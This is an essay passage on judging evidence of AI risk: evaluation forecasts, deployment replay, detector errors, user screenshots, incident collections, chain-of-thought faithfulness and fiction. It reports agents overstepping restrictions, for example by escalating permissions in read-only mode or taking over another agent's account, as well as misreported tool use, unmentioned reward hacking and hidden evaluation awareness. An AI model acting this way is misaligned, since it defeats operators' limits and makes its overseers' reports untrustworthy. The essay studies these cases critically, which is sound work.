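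The same line allows a forecast of the chance that at least one answer will be bad when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of getting at least one bad answer can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce one. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of a bad answer, it is about 86%.

#### How well the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen in samples of 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Most of these errors involved tiny probabilities.

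A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, did worse. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they can lead a developer to believe that an unsafe model is safe.

The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When no prompt in the small sample had made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average. That is accurate enough to be useful, but Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

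#### What the forecasts assume

The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the queries the model receives in use, so it addresses only the problem of too few test runs. The assumption would fail if an attacker changed tactics after each refusal, or if users found new things to do with a more capable model.

The forecast also depends on only ten queries, so a few unusual ones can change the slope of the line. The line may also stop being straight beyond the range of the data. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, because checking a forecast about billions of queries would require running billions of queries. They expect the line to continue beyond that range, but they have not shown that it does.

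Most of the tests on dangerous substances used the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 answers per query and looked for a keyword. For some substances they had to sample 500, because too few queries had produced any failures for them to fit a line. Repeating a query hundreds of times would take much more time and compute for an agent whose task lasts hours.

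Later work tries to reduce the amount of sampling needed. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, interrupt the model partway through its answers and use more of their samples to continue the partial answers that seem most likely to end badly, judging by the model's internal activity. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a better way to score estimates of probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion against the true values.

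### Replaying real conversations

Testers can make test runs resemble ordinary use by starting from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders based on GPT-5 Thinking checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies was the forecast of how often the new model would misbehave in use. After the release, the researchers checked the forecast by running the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

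OpenAI also tests its models on what it calls challenging prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For GPT-5.4, the two methods and the graders' later measurements compare as follows:

| Type of content | Failures on challenging prompts | Forecast from replayed conversations, per 100,000 replies | Measured in use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
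| Violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |

Failure rates on the challenging prompts are generally far higher than in real use, as expected from how OpenAI selected those prompts. Readers can't estimate the rate in use by dividing the test rate by a fixed factor, because the factor is about 150 for hate and 1,200 for violence. No factor works for non-violent wrongdoing, where the challenging prompts produced no failures but real conversations did.

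Results on challenging prompts can also be misleading about whether a model has improved. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. For the 13 types of content whose rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change for 12, and challenging prompts for 7. One likely reason is that the replayed conversations are a random sample of ordinary use, whereas OpenAI chose the challenging prompts because earlier models had failed on them. Replaying also largely avoids evaluation awareness, since GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with nearly all of the traditional tests.

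The forecasts of exact rates are less impressive. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, but assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like its predecessor would have worked about as well. The forecasts from replayed conversations were more accurate than that assumption in only 11 of 20 categories, and a prespecified statistical test found no overall advantage. They did better in categories where rates changed substantially, which is where developers most need forecasts, and were more accurate in 8 of those 11.

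Williams and colleagues' forecasts were furthest off for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live system, and estimate that the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5 if the two had matched.

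A close match is harder to achieve for agents, because their actions depend on files and websites that keep changing. To forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent inside the company, the researchers started from about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees with GPT-5.4. They couldn't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, so another model imitated the responses of its tools. When this second model had access to the original session, the code and records of past responses, a third model could not reliably tell the imitation from real tool responses. When the researchers replayed the sessions with GPT-5.4 in this way, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real sessions.

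#### Which use the rates describe

The ChatGPT figures cover only part of ordinary use. The researchers left out business customers, software that connects to the models directly, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Rates also changed over time. For the typical category, they varied more during the life of one model than between successive models, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. A single rate from ordinary use is therefore an average over a particular period and group of users.

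Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private data, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat estimates are accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a rare one, at least in chat.

OpenAI says that its method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a behaviour would still occur 50 times in 10 million messages. For anything rarer, OpenAI continues to rely on red-teaming and other targeted tests.

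### When the detector makes mistakes

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so every rate measured at this scale depends on an automated detector, which will miss some cases and raise some false alarms. When the behaviour is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even if the false alarm rate is very low.

In this invented example, a company monitors 10 million sessions, of which 1 in 10,000 contain the behaviour. The detector catches 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions:

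| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,999 | 10,799 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,201 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 7.4% of the flags are correct. If the company reported the number of flags as the number of cases, it would overstate the problem almost elevenfold. If it knew the detector's error rates exactly, it could correct the figure:

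true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of real cases caught − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives an estimated true rate of (0.00108 − 0.001) / (0.8 − 0.001), or about 1 in 10,000. But this estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the company believed that rate was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the estimate would more than double.

An easier method is to have people check a random sample of the flags. If they read 1,000 and confirm 74, the company can estimate that between about 640 and 990 of all the flagged sessions are real cases. Missed cases are much harder to count this way. Only about 1 in 50,000 of the unflagged sessions contains the behaviour, so a random check of 10,000 would probably find none. By the calculation for clean results, there could still be up to about 3,000 missed cases, several times as many as the detector had found. The company could instead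 test the detector on known cases, but that would show only how well it catches cases like those.

#### How OpenAI estimated the errors

Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated for its system cards, and they acknowledge that these may be imperfect. The forecasts and the measured outcomes both depend on the same graders, so comparing them doesn't test whether the graders are accurate. If a grader wrongly flagged 4 in every 100,000 harmless replies, that alone could produce the measured self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000, and the forecast would contain the same error. The close agreement shows that OpenAI can predict how often its graders will flag replies, which is useful for spotting changes but does not establish the true rate.

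The researchers also searched for kinds of misbehaviour they had not thought of in advance. They did not measure how many the search would miss, but assumed it would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. It found none for GPT-5.4. If the assumption is right, any new kind is unlikely to have occurred more often than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies, because a behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average and have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. There is little evidence for the assumption. The researchers showed that their search would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was relatively common.

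*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), an earlier OpenAI study, measured detector errors more directly. It used AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened and assess whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. This can reveal failures that are hard to recognise from a single reply. For instance, one user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the problem became apparent only when the user reported that the macro had deleted everything.

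Sheahan tested the judges on a mixture of real conversations and red-team examples that human experts had labelled. More capable judges found more of the real problems while avoiding false alarms. But the test set deliberately contained a higher proportion of bad conversations than ordinary use does, which makes false alarms look less important than they are. If half of the sessions in such a set were bad, 99.9% of the flags from the detector in the invented example would be correct, compared with 7.4% in the 10 million sessions. Sheahan reports the judges' performance as an F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases found, but correcting a count requires separate figures for missed cases and false alarms.

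The study reports that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models. It does not report how often violations occur across all conversations. To estimate that, OpenAI would also need to know how often they occur in conversations where the user's mood does not worsen. Some of the failures that matter most may be in those conversations, since a user who believes a confident but false answer has no reason to become upset.

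## Accounts given by users, reporters and the models themselves

Few people outside the AI companies can search millions of conversations, so most people learn how AI systems behave from accounts such as a user's screenshot, an official's anecdote repeated by a reporter, or a model's explanation of its own conduct. Philosophers call this kind of evidence testimony.

C. A. J. Coady argued in *Testimony* (1992) that we cannot do without testimony. To confirm that people usually tell the truth, we would have to compare what they say with the facts, and we would know most of those facts only from other people. Elizabeth Fricker argued in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that this does not entitle us to believe whoever happens to be speaking. A listener should watch for signs that the speaker is insincere or not competent on the subject. When several reports agree, the listener also needs to know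 whether the speakers found out separately, because ten people who repeat one mistaken witness are no better evidence than the witness alone.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

In late May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a summit in London. According to a summary published by the host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, he described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's permission to strike. The operator sometimes refused, so the drone killed the operator. When its trainers penalised it for this, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages.

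A screenshot of the summary spread on Twitter, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. News reports followed on 1 June. The web address of Vice's article still contains the words "ai controlled drone goes rogue kills human operator". The War Zone compared the anecdote to the *Terminator* films. On 2 June the Society added a notice in which Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force said his remarks had been taken out of context, according to Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator*.

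Hamilton had not observed the event, although he knew the subject and looked like an ideal witness because he was in charge of testing AI for the Air Force. The story came without a date, system name or test report. All the news coverage went back to one summary of one talk, so the number of outlets that ran the story added no evidence.

The correction is also testimony, and the Air Force had an obvious interest in it. Still, a real test would probably have left some other trace, and nobody has produced one. This counts against the first version, even though officials seldom invent stories that embarrass their employer. Hamilton never withdrew his opinion that such an outcome is plausible. Readers can judge that opinion by his reasoning, but it is not a report of something that happened.

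### Who was speaking on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents only, opened in late January 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that activates a language model at intervals and lets it act. Within days, they appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism, publishing manifestos against humanity and inventing a secret language. Li (2026) recalls in *The Moltbook Illusion* that Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

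People had several ways to get their own words or ideas onto the site:

- They could post directly. The security researcher Gal Nagli, quoted in NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?*, said that anyone with an access key could publish text that looked like an agent's.
- They could tell an agent what to post.
- They could write its personality file. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how these files set an agent's beliefs, character and posting rules.
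- The platform's own instructions suggested topics, including "start a discussion about AI/agent life".
- They could make up a screenshot. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most viral ones to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist.

Researchers have tried to estimate how much of the content came from people. Li used the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents typically check the site every four hours or more, so regular gaps between posts suggest that nobody is intervening. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's gaps by their average, and classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Propensity Labs, in *Humans on Moltbook*, judged posts mainly by asking a language model about their style. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, used its own detector.

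| | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li | 9,838 agents with at least five posts | 54.8% human-influenced, 15.3% autonomous, 29.9% unclear |
| Propensity Labs | The 1,000 most popular posts | About two-thirds probably written by people |
| GPTZero | A sample of posts | 87.3% AI-written, 6% written by people |

These figures measure different things. If a person tells a model to write a post, GPTZero should count the post as AI-written, while Li may count its author as human-influenced. The samples also differ. People may well have written a larger share of the popular posts than of the rest, and in GPTZero's sample the 6% of posts written by humans drew about 42% of the comments.

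Li also looked for the first post on each of six themes that had made headlines. The first posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from agents with irregular timing, and the first anti-human manifesto came from an agent in the unclear range. The habit of writing about "my human" followed the platform's suggestions. The origin of the secret language was uncertain.

The timing method is weaker than these precise figures suggest. Li had no posts of known origin on which to test it. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts at random on half of those occasions would score about 0.7, in the unclear range, even if nobody interfered with it. The site also went offline for what Li gives as 44 hours. If that gap counts, an agent that otherwise posted every four hours for the full 14 days would score just above 1 and become "human-influenced". (The times Li gives for the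 shutdown are nearly 68 hours apart, which would raise the score further.)

Li uses the restart to validate the method, because Moltbook had reset every agent's login, but interprets it in two incompatible ways. Li writes in one passage that human-operated agents returned first because their owners logged them in again, and in another that scheduled agents returned first and did not need anyone to log them in. If either result would have counted as confirmation, the restart cannot validate the method.

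The 54.8% figure therefore deserves little confidence, but the case against the headlines does not depend on it. A person could easily have written a manifesto that appears on Moltbook, told an agent to write it or configured an agent to produce it, so its appearance is very weak evidence that agents left to themselves turn against people, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Attributing everything to people would be equally wrong. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes Cobus Greyling, who works for a company that develops agents, as saying that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". But a person can tell an agent to post every few hours without deciding what it will write. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that posting volume and spam shifted when the platform's instructions changed, while the flattering tone and uniform vocabulary persisted, which suggests that those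 came from the models.

### What a screenshot leaves out

A screenshot of a chat usually omits the earlier prompts, the system prompt, any personality or memory settings, the exact model and the number of attempts. Even when the screenshot is genuine, leaving out the number of attempts can mislead readers as badly as a forgery would. If a model gives an alarming reply 2% of the time, a user who asks 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one.

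Even a public share link does not show how many other conversations the user started, and it may omit personal settings. To make a case checkable, the user would have to publish the whole conversation with the settings and model version, say how many times they tried, and let others repeat it.

With agents, traces outside the agent's own record help even more. In the matplotlib case, the attack on the maintainer was published, so readers don't need to trust a screenshot to know that it exists. The agent's owner later released its system prompt. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the prompt was not explicitly designed to trigger such behaviour, but readers still have to take the owner's word that it is complete.

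### A collection of 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, collected transcripts that users had posted online. They searched X (formerly Twitter) from October 2025 to March 2026 for posts that mentioned AI along with either scheming or a shocked reaction, and that contained an image or share link. The search returned about 3.4 million posts, which a cheap language model filtered down to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence of scheming or related behaviour, and 895 scored at least 5. After removing duplicates and experiments, the researchers had 698 incidents.

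The researchers verified most of these incidents only by having the model judge whether the post was plausible. They instructed it to mark down jokes, advertising, missing context and ordinary errors, and to choose the lower score when unsure. They read the highest-scoring posts themselves and investigated the background of some. They mention contacting the people who wrote the posts, but only as a possible further step. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence or doubts about credibility, and only 30 scored 7 or more.

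Two experts rated 52 posts to check Claude's scoring. The experts' scores agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude's agreed with their consensus at 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude therefore reads a post roughly as an expert would. But Claude and the experts saw only the posts, so their agreement does not establish that the posts are true.

The check is also too small to measure false alarms. Only 895 of the 183,420 posts, about 0.5%, scored 5 or more. If Claude had wrongly given such a score to 0.3% of all the posts, about 550 of those 895 would be mistakes, and a test on 52 selected posts could not reveal an error rate that low.

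Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use of agents or changes in reporting could explain the increase. The project has continued, and Eastern Eye (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents for 2026, most of them posted by software developers.

The claims became stronger as others repeated them. After the project counted over 300 incidents in July 2026, the OECD's automated monitor created an entry from the coverage, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). According to its explanation, the article "clearly describes multiple realized harms". Anyone who adds this entry to the project's figures counts the same posts twice. The columnist Satyen K. Bordoloi complains that the original study relies on its language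 rather than its data. That is partly fair, since "incident" is a strong word for a post that scores 5. But the study includes a warning that its most severe cases may have been ordinary errors.

The collection is more useful for showing that a behaviour can occur. In one case, an agent lost access to the chat service Discord and took over another agent's account to continue posting. If the report is authentic, it shows that a deployed agent can get around a restriction its operator has imposed. A shorter list, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR found both overreach and deception in 25 of them, but found no case in which an agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs.

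### Can a model explain what it did?

Users often ask a model why it did something and then post the answer as a confession. In one case from the X collection, an agent recommended a design that would keep it at the centre of a system. When the user challenged it, the agent "admitted" to a "control bias". Shaffer Shane and colleagues list this under power-seeking, but the agent only made a recommendation, and the confession is the only evidence of a motive. A model inclined to agree with a dissatisfied user might have produced the same words whatever the cause of the recommendation.

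A model's confession counts as evidence only if the model is competent to report on its own workings. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it repeated the common schoolbook explanation of carrying the one instead of describing the method it had used.

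Later in 2025, Jack Lindsey tested whether models could do better, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation. He then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. Lindsey had chosen the concept, so he knew the right answer.

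With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. It never claimed to notice one in 100 trials without an injection. Its false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%, so a positive report would have a likelihood ratio of at least about 7. The lack of a report is only weak evidence that nothing was injected, since the model missed most of the injected concepts.

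This is good evidence that some reports depend on a model's internal state, but it does not show that a model can explain why it deleted a user's files. Nobody planted the reason for that action, so researchers cannot check the explanation in the same way.

### What a chain of thought leaves out

A model writes its chain of thought before it answers, so it is not responding to an accusation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the chain of thought includes what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. Others told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. The researchers selected cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer because of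 the hint, and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged using it.

"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" tested whether models that used a hint to answer a question mentioned the hint in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in six environments where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw. It learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the environments it mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

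These results weaken inferences from a model's silence about a hint much more than inferences from its acknowledgement of one. Suppose a model acknowledges a hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and wrongly credits a hint in 1% (an invented figure) of the cases where it did not. An acknowledgement then has a likelihood ratio of 25. Silence has a ratio of about 0.76, which would lower a reader's belief that the model used the hint only from 50% to 43%.

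Newer models still leave things out of their accounts. Claude Mythos 5, for example, left out its awareness that it was being tested. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face often admitted in writing that they had no authorisation.

Another model summarises Claude's chain of thought before users see it, so a screenshot of Claude's "thinking" shows only that summary. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found a screenshot in which the summarising model appeared to refuse to process disguised text from Claude. They suggest that Claude may have been deceiving the summariser, but could not verify the screenshot.

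#### Evidence of intent or more output

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind defend chains of thought as evidence in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They point out that a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but needs the chain of thought to store intermediate steps in a harder task. When they made the hints complicated enough to require such steps, it became much easier to see that the models were using the hints. On this view, a chain of thought is most informative about elaborate plans, which worry people most.

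Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues treat a model's intermediate text as more output that happens to improve the answer. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), they trained models to solve mazes using written search steps. Models trained with steps from the wrong maze still solved new mazes about as well as those trained with the correct steps, and sometimes better. Intermediate text can therefore help a model without describing a valid route to the answer. But the models were small and trained on one kind of puzzle, so the result does not show that the text is equally uninformative when a large model plans an attack over thousands of steps.

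Some conclusions do not depend on who is right. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, was working in a read-only mode. The agent acknowledged this restriction in its chain of thought, then escalated its permissions and wrote a file anyway. If the record is genuine, the agent broke the restriction, whatever its chain of thought means. We can also rule out that the instruction never reached the agent, because the agent put it into words. If such passages regularly come before violations, a company can use them as an alarm without deciding whether the agent has intentions.

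The words alone do not justify the further claim that Codex meant to defy its user. Researchers can test a stated motive by removing it and letting the model continue, as Macar and colleagues did with the blackmail scenario. Where no such test has been run, Shaffer Shane and colleagues advise extra caution about the incidents in their collection that rest mainly on a chain of thought, and are more confident in those that rest mainly on the agent's actions.

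## Fiction and written scenarios as evidence

People often bring up novels and films when they discuss what AI systems will do, although a novelist, unlike a user who posts a screenshot, doesn't claim that the events happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, complained in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that more than half the time he raised the subject, people first mentioned something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

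### Yudkowsky's argument

Fiction writers choose events that make a good story. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct without warning. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than human heroes defeating an invasion of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. The selection effect is extreme because the writer invents the cases as well as selecting them.

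Films about AI systems turning on their makers are very weak evidence that advanced AI systems will do so. Studios would very probably have made such films whether or not the claim is true, because conflict sells tickets. If the probability of such a film is 0.99 when the claim is true and 0.98 when it is false (both invented figures), the likelihood ratio is about 1.01. The film should then raise a reader's belief in the claim from 10% to about 10.1%.

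A story can be stronger evidence if its author knows the subject and would have written it differently had the facts looked different. Yudkowsky learned this from his own mistake. In a discussion about whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone cited a character from Vernor Vinge's science fiction who had this kind of technology but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending someone who had never existed. He could reasonably have said that Vinge chose to depict the character that way, perhaps because of what Vinge expected to happen. The story would then be a kind of testimony, and its value would depend on Vinge's knowledge and his reasons for writing it.

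Yudkowsky also objects that a story has to be specific where a forecaster would be uncertain. He parodies a story that keeps the uncertainty, with a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20% probability. A novelist has to choose one weapon, and the reader then remembers a single future.

Starting a forecast from a future depicted in fiction skips most of the work of narrowing down the possibilities. Suppose AI could develop in 1,024 equally plausible ways, and a film depicts one of them. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 256 would raise the probability of that one from about 0.1% to only 20%. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like the film treats it as a serious candidate without having any of this evidence.

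Yudkowsky thinks that *The Matrix* influences which questions people ask about AI, so that they picture robot armies and ask who will win, when they might have asked what kinds of artificial mind are possible. This happens even though they know the film is fiction. Nobody who had watched the *Terminator* films hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, when the nuclear war in those films begins. But people still point out that building a very smart AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if that were a historical case.

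His evidence for this effect is weak. It consists of his own conversations and a remark that even glimpsing a single word can strongly influence people's probability estimates. Psychologists have since failed to replicate several well-known findings of that sort. Experiments with stories and scenarios are better evidence.

### How stories affect belief

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes an experiment with 115 people at a 1982 forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The combination can't be more probable than the suspension alone, because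 it includes the suspension. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

The invasion gives a reason for the break in relations, which makes the scenario easier to believe, even though adding the invasion makes it less probable. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but in other experiments most people made the same error with both options in front of them. The error became much less common when Tversky and Kahneman asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description. A reader can assess a scenario in a similar way by imagining 100 possible futures and estimating how many would include every event in the story.

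Here is an invented scenario with five steps:

1. A company builds an agent that can do most AI research.
2. The agent acquires a goal that its developers did not intend.
3. The developers' tests fail to reveal this.
4. The agent gets out of the company's control.
5. It does serious damage.

If each step has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the probability of the whole story is

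0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

A reader who finds every step likely may therefore believe a story that will probably not happen. But this calculation gives only the probability of the story, and the same damage could come about in another way. If the story had a 33% chance of happening, and the damage had a 20% chance of occurring when the story did not, the total probability of the damage would be 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.20, or about 46%. Critics of a detailed scenario sometimes forget this and dismiss the outcome because one path to it is improbable.

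People also absorb false information from stories. In *Learning Facts from Fiction* (2003), Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger had people read short stories containing true and false statements about the real world, then gave them a general-knowledge test. In three experiments, readers used both the true and the false statements to answer questions, and they did so more after reading the stories more than once. Readers also became more likely to think they had known the supposed facts before the experiment.

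In *Learning Errors from Fiction* (2006), Marsh and Lisa Fazio then tried to prevent this. Warning readers that the stories might contain errors did not help. Asking them to press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

These experiments support Yudkowsky's view that knowing a story is invented is not enough to stop it from affecting what people believe. But they tested isolated facts, and someone who learns a wrong fact from a story does not necessarily come to expect a war with robots. The experiments do not show how far films change beliefs about AI.

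### What readers can learn from fiction

An invented situation can be useful even though it is not an observation. Galileo asked what would happen if heavier objects fell faster than lighter ones and someone tied a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the two together weigh more, so they should also fall faster than the heavy stone alone. This contradiction counts against the original belief, and Galileo found it without dropping anything. The argument works because readers can check each step.

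Philosophers disagree about whether novels can work this way. In *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), Gregory Currie accepts that people can learn from fiction, but he thinks its defenders have offered little evidence that they do, and he doubts the comparison with thought experiments. Catherine Elgin defends the comparison in *Fiction as Thought Experiment* (2014). In her view, an author, like an experimenter, can remove distractions so that a feature of real life stands out.

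Currie's doubts seem especially relevant to long stories about AI. Readers can check Galileo's reasoning in a minute, but a skilled novelist can keep them from noticing a weak step. Even if Elgin is right, readers still have to check whether the feature that stands out in the story occurs in the world.

Fiction is most useful against a claim that something is impossible. If someone says that an AI system without a body could not harm anyone, a story in which it hires people online suggests a way it could. The story may leave out an obstacle, since its author never had to carry out the plan, but the person making the claim now has to name that obstacle.

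A story can also expose an assumption. In Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), humanity discovers that it lives in a simulation run by beings who think far more slowly, so it has ages to plan in what those beings experience as moments. A reader who was confident that people could watch an AI system and switch it off in time may realise that they had assumed it would think at human speed. The story does not show that real systems will think faster, but the reader now knows to investigate whether they will.

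Colonel Hamilton's drone story is a reasonable thought experiment, though it was worthless as a report. If designers give a drone points for destroying targets and penalise it only for killing its operator, it still has other ways to avoid the operator's veto. Testers could build a simulation to see whether a real agent finds them.

The drone scenario may also remind readers of real cases. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. This is evidence that a system can collect rewards without doing what its designers wanted. Readers who recall the experiment because of the drone scenario should base any change of opinion on the experiment.

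### AI 2027

A scenario can also contain predictions that readers can later check. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, founded the project. He and his colleagues attached dates and figures to many of the story's events.

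Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who didn't check the scenario's date could mistake it for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. There is also a selection effect, because people whose 2021 forecasts failed were less likely to attract readers for a sequel.

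#### How the authors grade it

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) sets out a method with four steps:

1. Write a detailed, concrete account of how the future will go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly on track or going in a different direction. If they are on track, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the scenario.
4. Speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast accordingly.

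The speed is a multiplier, so 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

An exchange about *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside reader's 2025 review of the scenario, illustrates why the speed of progress relative to a forecast is more informative than the delay in months. The reviewer found progress about a month behind the scenario and called its early predictions "substantially vindicated". A commenter replied that those predictions were for August, only four months after publication, so a month's delay meant progress was 20–25% slower than projected. At 80% of the predicted speed, an event that the scenario places 24 months after publication would happen six months late.

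In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 and put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. These were some of the results:

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
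| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

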